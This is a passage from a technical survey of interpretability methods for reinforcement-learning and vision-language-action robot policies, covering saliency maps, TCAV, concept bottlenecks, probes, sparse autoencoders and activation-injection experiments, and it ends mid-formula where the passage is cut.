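*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* applies that procedure to rewards instead of policies. The researchers trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal square and 0 otherwise. The network received the grid before and after each move. The correct rule depends on both grids, because an agent standing on the goal hides it, but the gradients were large only for the second grid.

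The saliency map led the researchers to guess that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. They confirmed this by testing the network on grids they made by hand. Its output was close to 1 with the goal removed, close to 0 with two goals and the agent standing on one of them, and negative with many goals.

The saliency map of the learned reward was brightest over the score display in Seaquest, a submarine game, and over the ball in Breakout. The maps differed because Seaquest updates its score at the same moment as the reward, so a change in the score pixels reveals the reward. Breakout updates its score one step later.

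However, finding a wrong rule in a learned reward didn't show what a policy trained on it would do. Putting two goals in the grid world badly distorted the learned reward's output, but a policy trained on that reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In Seaquest, removing the score display, the most salient feature, didn't widen the gap between the two policies. With the display, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, against 1,746 for the one trained on the true reward. Without it, the figures were 540 and 934.

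A policy depends on how rewards compare with one another. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every gradient ten times as large but doesn't change the best policy. A small change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can change the policy completely. You can't tell these cases apart from a saliency map of the reward. The grid-world reward would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that made all the goals disappear, because the agent would then earn the reward without reaching a goal.

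### Do maps help people understand an agent?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this with 124 people with no background in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at each of 14 decisions, predicted which object it would attack. They then saw its choice. Some also saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each option, some saw both, and some saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

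People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across the four groups, those who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The difference for saliency maps was smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.086), even though half of the people who saw maps also saw the bars.

Saliency maps and reward bars helped participants notice different things. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen saliency maps. All eight who noticed that its predictions exaggerated the danger of harming its allies had seen reward bars.

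More explanation didn't reliably improve predictions. On three of the decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some participants complained of having too much to take in, and the group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. These maps were also easier to interpret than most. Each one covered a named property, such as an object's health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, so participants had less to guess than they would with a blurred patch. (Later studies have compared saliency maps directly with explanations in terms of concepts.)

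### Attention and attribution in recent robot policies

The practice that Atrey and colleagues criticised has continued with VLAs, often with attention weights instead of gradients or blurs. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents maps in which wall tiles, countertops and clutter receive little attention, and concludes that the model has "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". The maps alone can't support that conclusion, since Gerigk and colleagues' $\pi_0$ kept following a misleading visual cue even after training had pushed its attention away from the image. Testing immunity directly means adding clutter and counting failures.

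*TuringPAI* (2026) compares two versions of a driving model using Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. One version's maps are more concentrated on cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but the paper describes this only as a qualitative difference that varies between camera views.

Saliency maps are more convincing when they are shown alongside the policy's behaviour. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), a two-armed robot packs groceries on instruction. When told to pack the hand soap, a policy trained on standard demonstrations attended to the inside of a small box and packed the gum. A policy trained on the researchers' own kind of data attended to the soap and packed it. In 3 of 20 trials, this second policy packed an item that the instruction didn't name. After a further round of training, it did so in none. With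 so few trials, the improvement could be due to chance, but the counts do measure the failure that the map is supposed to explain.

Some researchers test whether a map is faithful, meaning that the regions it highlights affect the decision. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) alters the highlighted regions and measures how far the log-probability of the original action falls. If the action's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. The paper also scores how well each map agrees with what is semantically relevant, and combines the two scores into one. The combined score could mislead anyone looking for spurious features, because a map that correctly showed that the model depends on the wallpaper would score lower for highlighting it.

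A fall in performance after masking also needs a control, since any damage to the input might confuse the policy. *See like a Robot* (2026) includes one for a VLA that receives the 3D coordinates of each point in the image. Hiding the coordinates of the target object and the robot lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks. Success was 51.5% with the same mask moved to an irrelevant place and 52.5% with as many scattered pixels hidden, so the amount of missing data doesn't explain the drop. This is good evidence that the policy uses the regions containing the object and the robot. It doesn't show which property of the object the policy uses, and any competent policy would struggle to grasp an object whose position it didn't have.

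In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested saliency maps more practically, by using them in training. They blended unrelated pictures into the camera images, mostly where saliency was low. In simulation, changes in background and clutter then lowered the policies' success rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 24 when the blending was uniform. The maps must therefore have contained useful information about which regions to preserve. But the method preserves whatever the policy already depends on, which could include a spurious feature that is salient early in training.

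Attention maps can also obscure where information comes from. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention routes inside $\pi_{0.5}$ and measured its success on LIBERO. On the Goal suite, where the instruction determines the task, the policy normally succeeded in 96.0% of episodes. When the researchers stopped the action-producing part from attending to the text, it still succeeded in 96.5%. When they instead stopped the image and text from exchanging information beforehand, success fell to 11.5%. Most likely, the instruction had already influenced the network's representation of the image by the time the policy chose an action. A map of attention from actions to image patches would therefore seem to show the policy using only visual information, even though the patches also carried information from the instruction.

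Shi and colleagues found a different pattern in OpenVLA, which failed completely when they blocked its attention to the text during action generation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of gradient-based estimates also varies between models. The researchers used gradients to predict the effect of replacing parts of a network's internal activity, then made the replacements to check. The predictions were close for GR00T N1.7 but unreliable for $\pi_{0.5}$, especially in its early layers. A method that has passed a faithfulness test on one VLA therefore needs to be tested again on another.

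## Do explanations in terms of concepts reveal more?

A bright patch over the laptop in a heatmap doesn't show whether the policy responds to laptops, to dark rectangles or to one spot on the table. With concepts, a person can ask whether "laptop" or "table edge" matters to a decision. Researchers either test a trained network for a concept or build a policy that has to predict a list of concepts and can act only on those predictions.

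### Testing a finished network for a concept

The best-known test is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018. For the coffee-carrying arm, it would go like this:

1. A tester collects images with a laptop in them and images without one.
2. She runs them through the policy's network and records the activations in one hidden layer. Each image $x$ becomes a list of numbers, $h(x)$.
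3. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights give a direction $v$ in the layer, which points from "no laptop" towards "laptop".
4. She takes a set of test images and computes how fast an output $f$, such as the arm's sideways movement, changes as the activations move along that direction: $S(x) = \nabla_h f(h(x)) \cdot v$.
5. The TCAV score is the share of test images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

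Suppose the layer has two units and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one image is (0.5, 0.25), then $S$ is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so moving the activations slightly in the "laptop" direction would push the arm further aside. If the gradient for another image is (−1, 0.5), then $S$ is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. If $S$ is positive for 45 of 50 images, the score is 0.9.

The score depends only on the sign of $S$, not its size. If the laptop has no effect on the arm, $S$ should be zero, but a slight error in the direction could make it 0.01 for every image, which would give a perfect score of 1. Testers therefore repeat the procedure, because an accidental error will make $S$ positive in some runs and negative in others. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept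 and tested the scores for statistical significance.

TCAV also shares the blind spot of gradient-based saliency maps: once the laptop has pushed the sideways movement to its maximum, $S$ is zero.

### Policies that act only on concepts

A concept bottleneck policy has two parts. The concept predictor $g$ turns the camera image $s$ into values for a fixed list of concepts, and the action selector $f$ chooses an action from those values alone:

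$$\pi(s) = f(g(s)).$$

For the coffee arm, $g$ might output "laptop on the direct path: yes", "cup upright: yes" and "distance to table edge: 12 cm". A person can read these values as the arm moves. If the laptop is on the path and $g$ outputs "no", she can change the value to "yes" with a keystroke and see what the arm does next. This is a counterfactual test that changes the policy's concepts instead of the scene.

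The usual way to train both parts together is to minimise

$$L = L^{\text{RL}} + \lambda L^{C},$$

where $L^{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $L^{C}$ measures how far the predicted concepts are from the correct labels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the labels count.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, which have two successive bottlenecks. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second uses human-readable formulas to compute relations between those objects, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In a skiing game,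 one branch steers right when the signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree for one SCoBot based its move on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and made little use of the ball's position. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle is above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

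Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent while it kept playing. The SCoBots dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained on the same game, although nobody had found this shortcut in them before. Saliency maps for the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play. The maps weren't exactly wrong, since they included the opponent's paddle, but they gave viewers no reason to suspect a shortcut. Anyone who knows the game, however, would find it odd for a branch to compare the two paddles and leave out the ball. Because an unfamiliar picture can itself disrupt a network, the researchers also made a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

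To correct the agent, they deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new SCoBot could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the hidden opponent. The correction required no new data or changes to the game, but someone had to recognise that the agent should not rely on the opponent's position.

Across nine Atari games, with three training runs per agent, SCoBots did about as well as the deep networks or better. But they received the objects from software that reads the game's memory almost without error, so they didn't have to recognise them in images. When the researchers made the object data less reliable, by removing 5% of objects and shifting positions by a few pixels, the neural-network versions of the agents learned comparable policies in every game but one. A robot's camera can produce much worse errors.

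### Where the labels come from

Someone has to label the concepts in the concept predictor's training images. Earlier bottleneck policies needed a label for every state they met in training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) counts between 1 and 15 million labels for such a policy in five simple environments. Its own method needed between 300 and 5,000 and earned nearly the maximum reward in all five. At ten seconds per label, 5,000 labels for Pong would take about 14 hours, and the earlier method's 10 million would take more than three years of nonstop work.

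LICORICE needs fewer labels because it selects which images to have labelled. An untrained agent seldom gets far, so images from its early attempts may not include concepts that matter later. LICORICE therefore requests labels over several rounds, each with images from the current policy. It skips most frames at random, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It then trains several concept predictors and requests labels for the images on which they disagree most. For a yes-or-no concept, disagreement is one minus the share of predictors that give the most common answer. If three of five predictors answer "door open" and two answer "door closed", the score is 0.4, and the image is worth labelling. If all five agree, the score is 0.

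These labels came from the games' own code or memory, so they were more accurate than labels from a tired person would be. Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the labeller. In two grid worlds, the policies still earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward, even though about 30% of GPT-4o's labels were wrong in the first. In the other three environments, they earned less than 25%. GPT-4o had particular trouble with exact positions and with speeds, which a single frame doesn't show. Newer models would probably do better.

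To test overrides, researchers in the same study changed each discrete concept value at random with probability 0.2, which sharply reduced the reward. The reward rose as they then restored the correct values one concept at a time. In one grid world, correcting only the concept "door open" made the agent choose the right action.

### Which concepts drive the actions?

A long list of concepts is expensive to label and hard to read, so designers have to choose. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose keeping the concepts that separate situations with different consequences. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that the agent can expect after action $a$ in state $s$. The distance between two states is

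$$D(s,s') = \max_a \lvert Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\rvert.$$

Suppose that with a laptop on the direct path, a detour is worth 10 and going straight is worth 2. Without the laptop, the detour is worth 8 and going straight is worth 10. The differences are 2 and 8, so $D$ is 8. If the list contains only "cup is red", the policy can't distinguish the two scenes and must act the same way in both. Adding "laptop on the direct path" makes them distinguishable.

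Let $\epsilon$ be the largest distance between any two states that the chosen concepts fail to separate. The researchers prove that the best policy on those concepts falls short of the best policy overall by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The guarantee is weak in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is 20,000, so even an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows a loss of 200.

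The experiments are more encouraging. With a quarter of the available concepts and perfect concept predictors, the method beat random choice and two simpler rules in four of five environments. Its advantage over the best alternative ranged from 5% in a boxing game to 159% in a pole-balancing task. The choice of concepts also affected how much overrides helped. When the researchers corrected half the concept values, policies built on the method's concepts earned 87% more reward than the next best in a grid world, but only 0.5% more in the boxing game.

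The method was not designed to avoid shortcuts. If the laptop stands near the left edge of the table in every training scene, "near the laptop" and "near the left edge" separate the same pairs of states, and the criterion favors neither.

An action selector may also barely use some of the concepts it receives. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) tested this in Go on a 7×7 board. It sorted a network's activations into 64 clusters and trained a policy that received only the number of the current cluster. Replacing that number with another one changed the policy's move in 69.4% of 2,500 interventions. A second test replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a given cluster was active. This lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points for the most common cluster, which was active in 33.0% of positions, but by 48.2 points for a cluster active in 15.4% of positions. How often a concept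 appears in an agent's explanations is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent depends on it.

The rest of this result warrants caution. The policy received only the cluster number, so its move could change only if the number did, and the 69.4% mainly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. The clusters have no names, so they aren't concepts in the sense of something a person can recognise. The opponent was also a weak test, since another of Pravetz's agents beat it in 98% of games while assigning every position to the same cluster. In the Atari game Breakout, the method produced policies no better than random play.

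### Shortcuts outside the vocabulary

If nobody includes "shadow" in the list of concepts, no explanation will mention shadows. A finished network can still use the shadow, and TCAV won't reveal this unless somebody collects pictures of shadows. In a strict bottleneck, however, the shadow can affect the action only by changing one of the listed concept values. Leaving a spurious feature off a bottleneck's list therefore makes it harder for the policy to use as well as harder for people to find, which is why deleting the opponent from the list fixed the Pong agent.

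Leaving out a concept that matters is worse. If the list has "table edge" but no "laptop", the bottleneck policy has the same problem as the robot whose list of reward features lacked the laptop, and it will rely on whatever substitute the list offers. A person can at least read the substitute's name. Delfosse and colleagues also acknowledge that some things don't fit their vocabulary of objects, such as the maze in the game MsPacman.

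One reply is to detect when the vocabulary is too small. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) does this for questions about why an agent didn't follow some other plan. Suppose a person asks why the robot didn't just lift the cup, when lifting would have failed. The system lists the concepts that were absent at that moment, perhaps "gripper open" and "lamp on". It then samples similar situations in which lifting succeeds. If lifting ever works with the lamp off, the system crosses out "lamp on". If "gripper open" holds every time, the system uses it as the explanation. If the system crosses out every concept, it reports that its vocabulary can't explain the failure.

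This method has the same weakness as the robot that estimated its own confidence from a person's pushes. If the lamp were on in every sampled success, "lamp on" would survive as a plausible explanation, and nothing would prompt the system to report a gap. The actual system attaches a probability to each explanation, which helps. In one test on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, it found the right concept but gave it a probability of only 0.51, because that concept was present in most situations. The method explains why an action fails in the agent's model of the world, not what the policy attends to.

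Another reply is to let an algorithm propose the vocabulary. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method called ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as candidate concepts. They used medical images with a deliberately planted hospital tag. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it was ineffective for planted stripes and for a blurred background. (Sparse autoencoders are a more recent attempt.)

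### When "laptop" means the table

A concept's name doesn't guarantee that the network computes that concept. Suppose one unit in a hidden layer responds to laptops and another to the table edge. A tester collects photographs for TCAV, and every laptop in them sits at the edge. Her images with a laptop produce activations near (1, 1), and those without produce (0, 0). The resulting direction for "laptop" is about (0.71, 0.71), a mixture of laptop and edge. If the policy responds only to the edge, its gradient is (0, 1), and $S$ is 0.71 for every image. TCAV then gives "laptop" a perfect score, although the policy ignores laptops. If she had photographed laptops all over the table, and edges with and without laptops, the direction would have been close to (1, 0) and $S$ close to zero.

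The same can happen inside a bottleneck. A predictor trained on scenes in which the laptop is at the left edge 95% of the time can output "laptop" whenever it detects the left edge, and be right in 95% of those scenes. Even if the action selector has learned the correct rule, to go around laptops, the arm still passes over a laptop in the middle of the table because the predictor misses it. The explanation then looks reassuring, since it shows the policy acting on "laptop" and not on "table edge".

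A high average accuracy doesn't rule this out. Raman and colleagues prove that even if every concept predictor is nearly perfect, the few remaining errors can make the policy confuse the two states it most needs to distinguish. Errors caused by a shortcut are especially worrying because they cluster in scenes where the correlation no longer holds. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, reports a mean accuracy of 91.9% for a bottleneck that predicted concepts such as "grasped" on recordings from the robot benchmark LIBERO-90. However, for any concept absent from 92% of images, a predictor could score 92% by always answering "no".

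There is some direct evidence that concept predictors fail outside their training data. When Ye and colleagues collected all their labels in a single round, the error in the predicted concepts on the pole-balancing task was four times as large (0.08 against 0.02), and the reward fell to 53% of the maximum. The experiment changed which states the agent visited and did not test background cues, but in both cases designers need to check the predictor on the scenes the finished policy will encounter.

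A bottleneck makes that check fairly easy. The tester can move the laptop around the table and read the "laptop" value at each position without running the arm. If the value follows the table edge, she has found the shortcut in the predictor. With an ordinary network, she would have to infer it from the arm's behaviour.

### Information that leaks through the scores

Concept predictors usually output a score between 0 and 1, and the score can carry information about more than the named concept, which is called concept leakage. Suppose "laptop on the path" gets 0.95 when the table edge is close and 0.90 when it is far away. A person reads both as "yes", but the action selector receives the numbers, so it can learn to respond to the table edge even though "table edge" isn't one of the listed concepts.

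Joint training can encourage this leak. For an image with a laptop on the path, the concept loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the score, so lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.90 raises that loss by $\ln(0.95/0.90)$, about 0.054. If $\lambda$ is 1 and information about the edge lowers the other part of the loss by more than that, training will favour the leak. The predictor's accuracy stays the same, because 0.90 still counts as a correct "yes".

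Designers can remove the incentive by training the parts separately. LICORICE holds the concept predictor fixed while it trains the action selector, so the reward can't influence the scores. But the scores may still vary with the table edge by accident, and the selector can use that variation. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the finer variation but also discards the predictor's uncertainty. The rounded scores can still reveal the edge, because a dozen yes-or-no concepts have 4,096 possible combinations, and some of them may occur only near the edge. To check a finished policy for leakage, a tester can round its scores and see whether its actions change.

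Some designs let extra information through on purpose. In *CDE* (2025), Mao, Liu and colleagues train a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. A vision-language model outlines the object that the robot needs, and the policy learns to reproduce the outline from an internal list of numbers. The policy also uses this list to choose its action. Because the list can contain other useful information, the policy can tolerate bad outlines. CDE beat all the alternatives on four of five simulated tasks and succeeded in 80% of trials on a physical arm. But a correct outline shows only that the policy has located the object, and its action may depend on something else in the list. SCoBots don't let extra information through, because Delfosse and colleagues wanted people to be able to follow every step.

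### Words against heat maps

Sreedharan and colleagues compared explanations in words with saliency maps in a puzzle game. The player had to push a box to a target, but first had to turn on a switch, which the instructions didn't mention. Whenever a participant tried something the rules didn't allow, the game restarted and displayed an explanation. One group read a statement of which condition was missing. The other saw a saliency map made with a variant of Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, and the highlighted region always included the switch.

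| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition, in words | 23 | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The researchers had discarded another 12 responses from people who didn't report looking at the explanation.

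In a separate test, 19 of 20 responses favoured a concept explanation over a message that only identified the failing action. For plans that were possible but too costly, 16 of 20 favoured the concept explanation over a list of each step's cost.

The large gap in time makes sense because the sentence stated the rule, while the map showed only a location. Words have a real advantage here for teaching someone a task. But the system already had the right concept, and nobody had to find out whether an agent was using a wrong one, so we can't learn from this experiment whether concept explanations expose shortcuts.

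### Shortcuts that people do and don't expect

Adebayo and colleagues tested this directly, though with image classifiers rather than robots. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers planted a spurious signal in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In a counterfactual test, they then added the signal to other images and counted the network as dependent on it if the network's answer switched to that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal networks whose answers switched less than 10% of the time.

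TCAV detected a network's dependence on the tag or the stripes when the testers knew about these features and included them among the concepts, but it struggled with the blur even then. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for networks that relied on a shortcut were statistically indistinguishable from the scores for networks that did not, so the test did not reveal the shortcut.

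Saliency maps showed a similar pattern, with more false alarms. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, maps for the dependent bone-age networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map of the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. Maps for sound networks, which didn't rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against its ideal map, a false alarm that didn't occur with TCAV.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Others saw TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a decision, or no explanation.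 The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Dependent model, no warning | Dependent model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the dependent model. Without a warning, explanations of any kind only lowered its rating to a lukewarm 3, compared with 4 from people who had no explanation.

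TCAV's advantage is smaller than it first appears. In both groups, the median rating fell by one point from the sound model to the dependent one, as it did with SmoothGrad. People given a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the dependent model partly because they also rated the sound model lower. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how much of the effect came from TCAV and how much from general suspicion.

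A tester who already suspects that a robot's policy relies on the table edge can check more directly by moving the laptop and watching the arm. TCAV would be most useful for cues that she can't easily change, such as the lighting in a room or the sharpness of a camera. But these cues, like background blur, affect much of the image at once and have no clear outline, so the result for blur is discouraging.

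## What do the activations inside robot policies show?

TCAV can detect only the concepts that a tester thought to collect pictures of. Some researchers now search the activations of VLAs more broadly, hoping to learn what a policy depends on without guessing it first. Finding a concept in the activations shows that the policy represents it. To show that the policy also uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the robot's behaviour changes too.

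### Reading a fact from the activations

A linear probe is a model that predicts a fact from the activations in one layer. For the coffee-carrying arm, a tester could record the activations $h$ in many scenes, then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ matches the laptop's measured position as closely as possible. If the prediction is accurate in new scenes, the layer contains the laptop's position.

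Information that a probe finds in a layer may not affect the arm's movement. In the earlier example of a layer with one unit for the laptop and another for the table edge, a probe could detect the laptop from the first unit even if the movement depended only on the second.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports something similar in five VLAs. A probe on the late layers of each could tell with over 99% accuracy whether the instruction was, for example, correct, empty or negated. But this difference often had little effect on what the robots did. When told not to do a task, $\pi_{0.5}$ did it in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% when told to do it. Naming a different object in the same scene had no statistically detectable effect on where the arm ended up. The policy rarely succeeded on LIBERO's Goal suite without an instruction, as Fang and colleagues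 also found, so it did make some use of the instruction.

The same researchers trained probes to predict the robot's actions, then removed the directions the probes found from the policies' activations. The policies then failed their tasks. This is evidence that the policies rely on information in those directions, though removing a direction can also remove other information the network stores there.

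### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe can find only what somebody has labelled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. In the version that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use, it rebuilds an activation $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises

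$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the $\alpha_i$ to zero. Many SAEs trained on VLAs replace the second term with a cap on the number of active features, often 64.

Suppose the laptop unit and the table-edge unit both have the value 1, so that $x = (1, 1)$. The SAE could reconstruct $x$ from two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1, or from the single direction (0.71, 0.71) with strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $1.41\lambda$ for the second. If the laptop is always near the edge, training will therefore favour a single feature for both.

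A researcher steers a policy by changing a feature while the robot runs, for instance by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations or holding its strength at a fixed value. If the feature seems to mean "move down" and the arm moves down after the change, the policy probably uses that feature to act. The researcher also has to test random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance might change what the arm does.

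Steering has trouble showing whether a policy tracks an object or has memorized its location, which is the question that matters most for shortcuts. If a cup stood in the same place in every recording, the SAE is likely to merge the cup and the place into one feature. Steering that feature would send the arm to the same spot whether the policy tracks the cup or has memorized the place. Grant and colleagues conclude that steering one feature can't separate the two, because an object and its training location vary together in every learned feature. That may be too strong for recordings in which objects move around. A tester could also steer the policy after moving the cup and see which way the arm goes, but most of the evidence would then come from moving the cup.

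### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues replaced a large part of the computation rather than steering a feature. They recorded a policy's activations while it carried out task A, then gave it scene B and the instruction for task B. At every step, they overwrote the activations in chosen layers with those recorded at the same step of task A. If the activations represented something like "pick up the cup", the policy should apply this to the objects in scene B, but if they represented positions, the arm should follow its path from task A.

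For $\pi_{0.5}$, they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in the action expert, the part of the network that produces the movements. They then measured whether the robot's actions were closer in direction to those from task A or task B. Their main figures exclude near-ties.

| Policy | Episodes | Task A wins, near-ties excluded | Task A wins, ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
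| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the figures that include ties are based on the velocity of the robot's hand and on somewhat fewer episodes, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable for those policies. When measured by its actions, X-VLA scores 39.5% with ties included, because 60% of its steps were near-ties. Only the result for $\pi_{0.5}$ is equally strong in both columns.

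The researchers then fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ for a physical arm and injected activations from one task into another. The two tasks were stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. With the toy instruction and activations from block stacking, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. With the block instruction and activations from the toy task, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it first reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 trials.

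Next they moved the object that the injected task called for by 10–15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, where it closed on nothing or picked up the wrong block if one was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements tied to coordinates and replay them instead of seeking out the objects in view.

### Does injection show that a policy replays positions?

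Several good controls indicate that the content of the recorded activations matters, and that not just any large change would tip the policy into a familiar movement. When the researchers injected random directions of the same size in 200 simulated episodes, the actions leaned towards task A in 45.5%, about what chance would give. On the physical arm, random directions produced the injected task in one of 48 trials. The recorded activations were unusual for scene B by a statistical measure of distance, but the random ones were at least as unusual.

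These controls don't address another worry, that injection removes the scene from the decision. Layer 17 is the last layer of $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert, so once the researchers overwrite it at every position that holds an upcoming action, the camera images can't affect the output. The policy normally starts from random noise and refines it into actions over ten steps. Grant and colleagues report that injection with the noise from the original run reproduces the original actions exactly, and they reused that noise on the physical arm, so the arm was in effect playing back a recording.

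The result of 50 out of 50 can't distinguish a policy that seeks cups from one that only remembers positions. Suppose a policy seeks cups perfectly. When the cup is 40 cm from the edge, the policy's last layer contains the command to move to 40 cm. If someone then moves the cup to 55 cm and injects the old activations, the arm goes to 40 cm, as it would under a policy that only remembers positions. However, when the physical arm was given the original task's instruction without injection, it did reach for the displaced object, which is evidence against it merely replaying positions.

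Other results need the same caution:

- **Less training data.** Fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ on a tenth of the demonstrations left the rate at 54 of 54 episodes. If overwriting the last layer fixes the output, the rate should be close to 100% however much data the policy had.
- **Partial injection.** An equal blend of live and recorded activations still leaves the scene some influence, and 34 of 35 episodes followed task A. With a quarter of the recorded activations, only 4 of 35 did. The researchers blended two layers in succession, though, so by the end the recording's share in the equal blend may have been nearer three quarters.
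- **Shuffled steps.** When they injected the steps of task A in random order, task A still won in 87.0% of episodes. An arm that receives the steps in the wrong order can hardly be carrying out the task, so a high score doesn't always mean that it did.
- **SmolVLA's low rate.** The researchers attribute it to the way the model alternates between layers that draw on vision and layers that don't. But in SmolVLA they could overwrite only part of what each layer passes on, and a weaker intervention might explain the lower rate just as well.

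In another of their experiments, the scene could still affect the policy's actions. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added one direction to the activations at an early layer of the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that processes images and text. The policy completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes with the direction for that task, compared with 139 with the real instruction, 12 with the filler alone, and 6 with the filler and a random direction. Everything after that layer ran as usual, so this is good evidence that $\pi_{0.5}$ uses the direction to choose its task. However, the objects were in their familiar places, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy finds them.

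The best evidence for dependence on position is still behavioural. On one of the perturbed versions of LIBERO, moving the objects cuts $\pi_{0.5}$'s success from 92–98% to 8–38%. The injection experiments also show that the last layers contain a specific movement, which we would expect of any policy that controls an arm. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the coordinates are absolute or relative to something in the scene. Shifting everything in the simulated world except the robot might have shown which they are.

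### Are most SAE features memorised?

If a policy has memorised its demonstrations, many of its SAE features might respond to one recording or one room. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, set out to count them. They trained SAEs on several layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA, labelled 30 features by hand for each of two fine-tuning datasets, and fitted a classifier that gives the probability that a feature is general. For policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, it is

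$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r),$$

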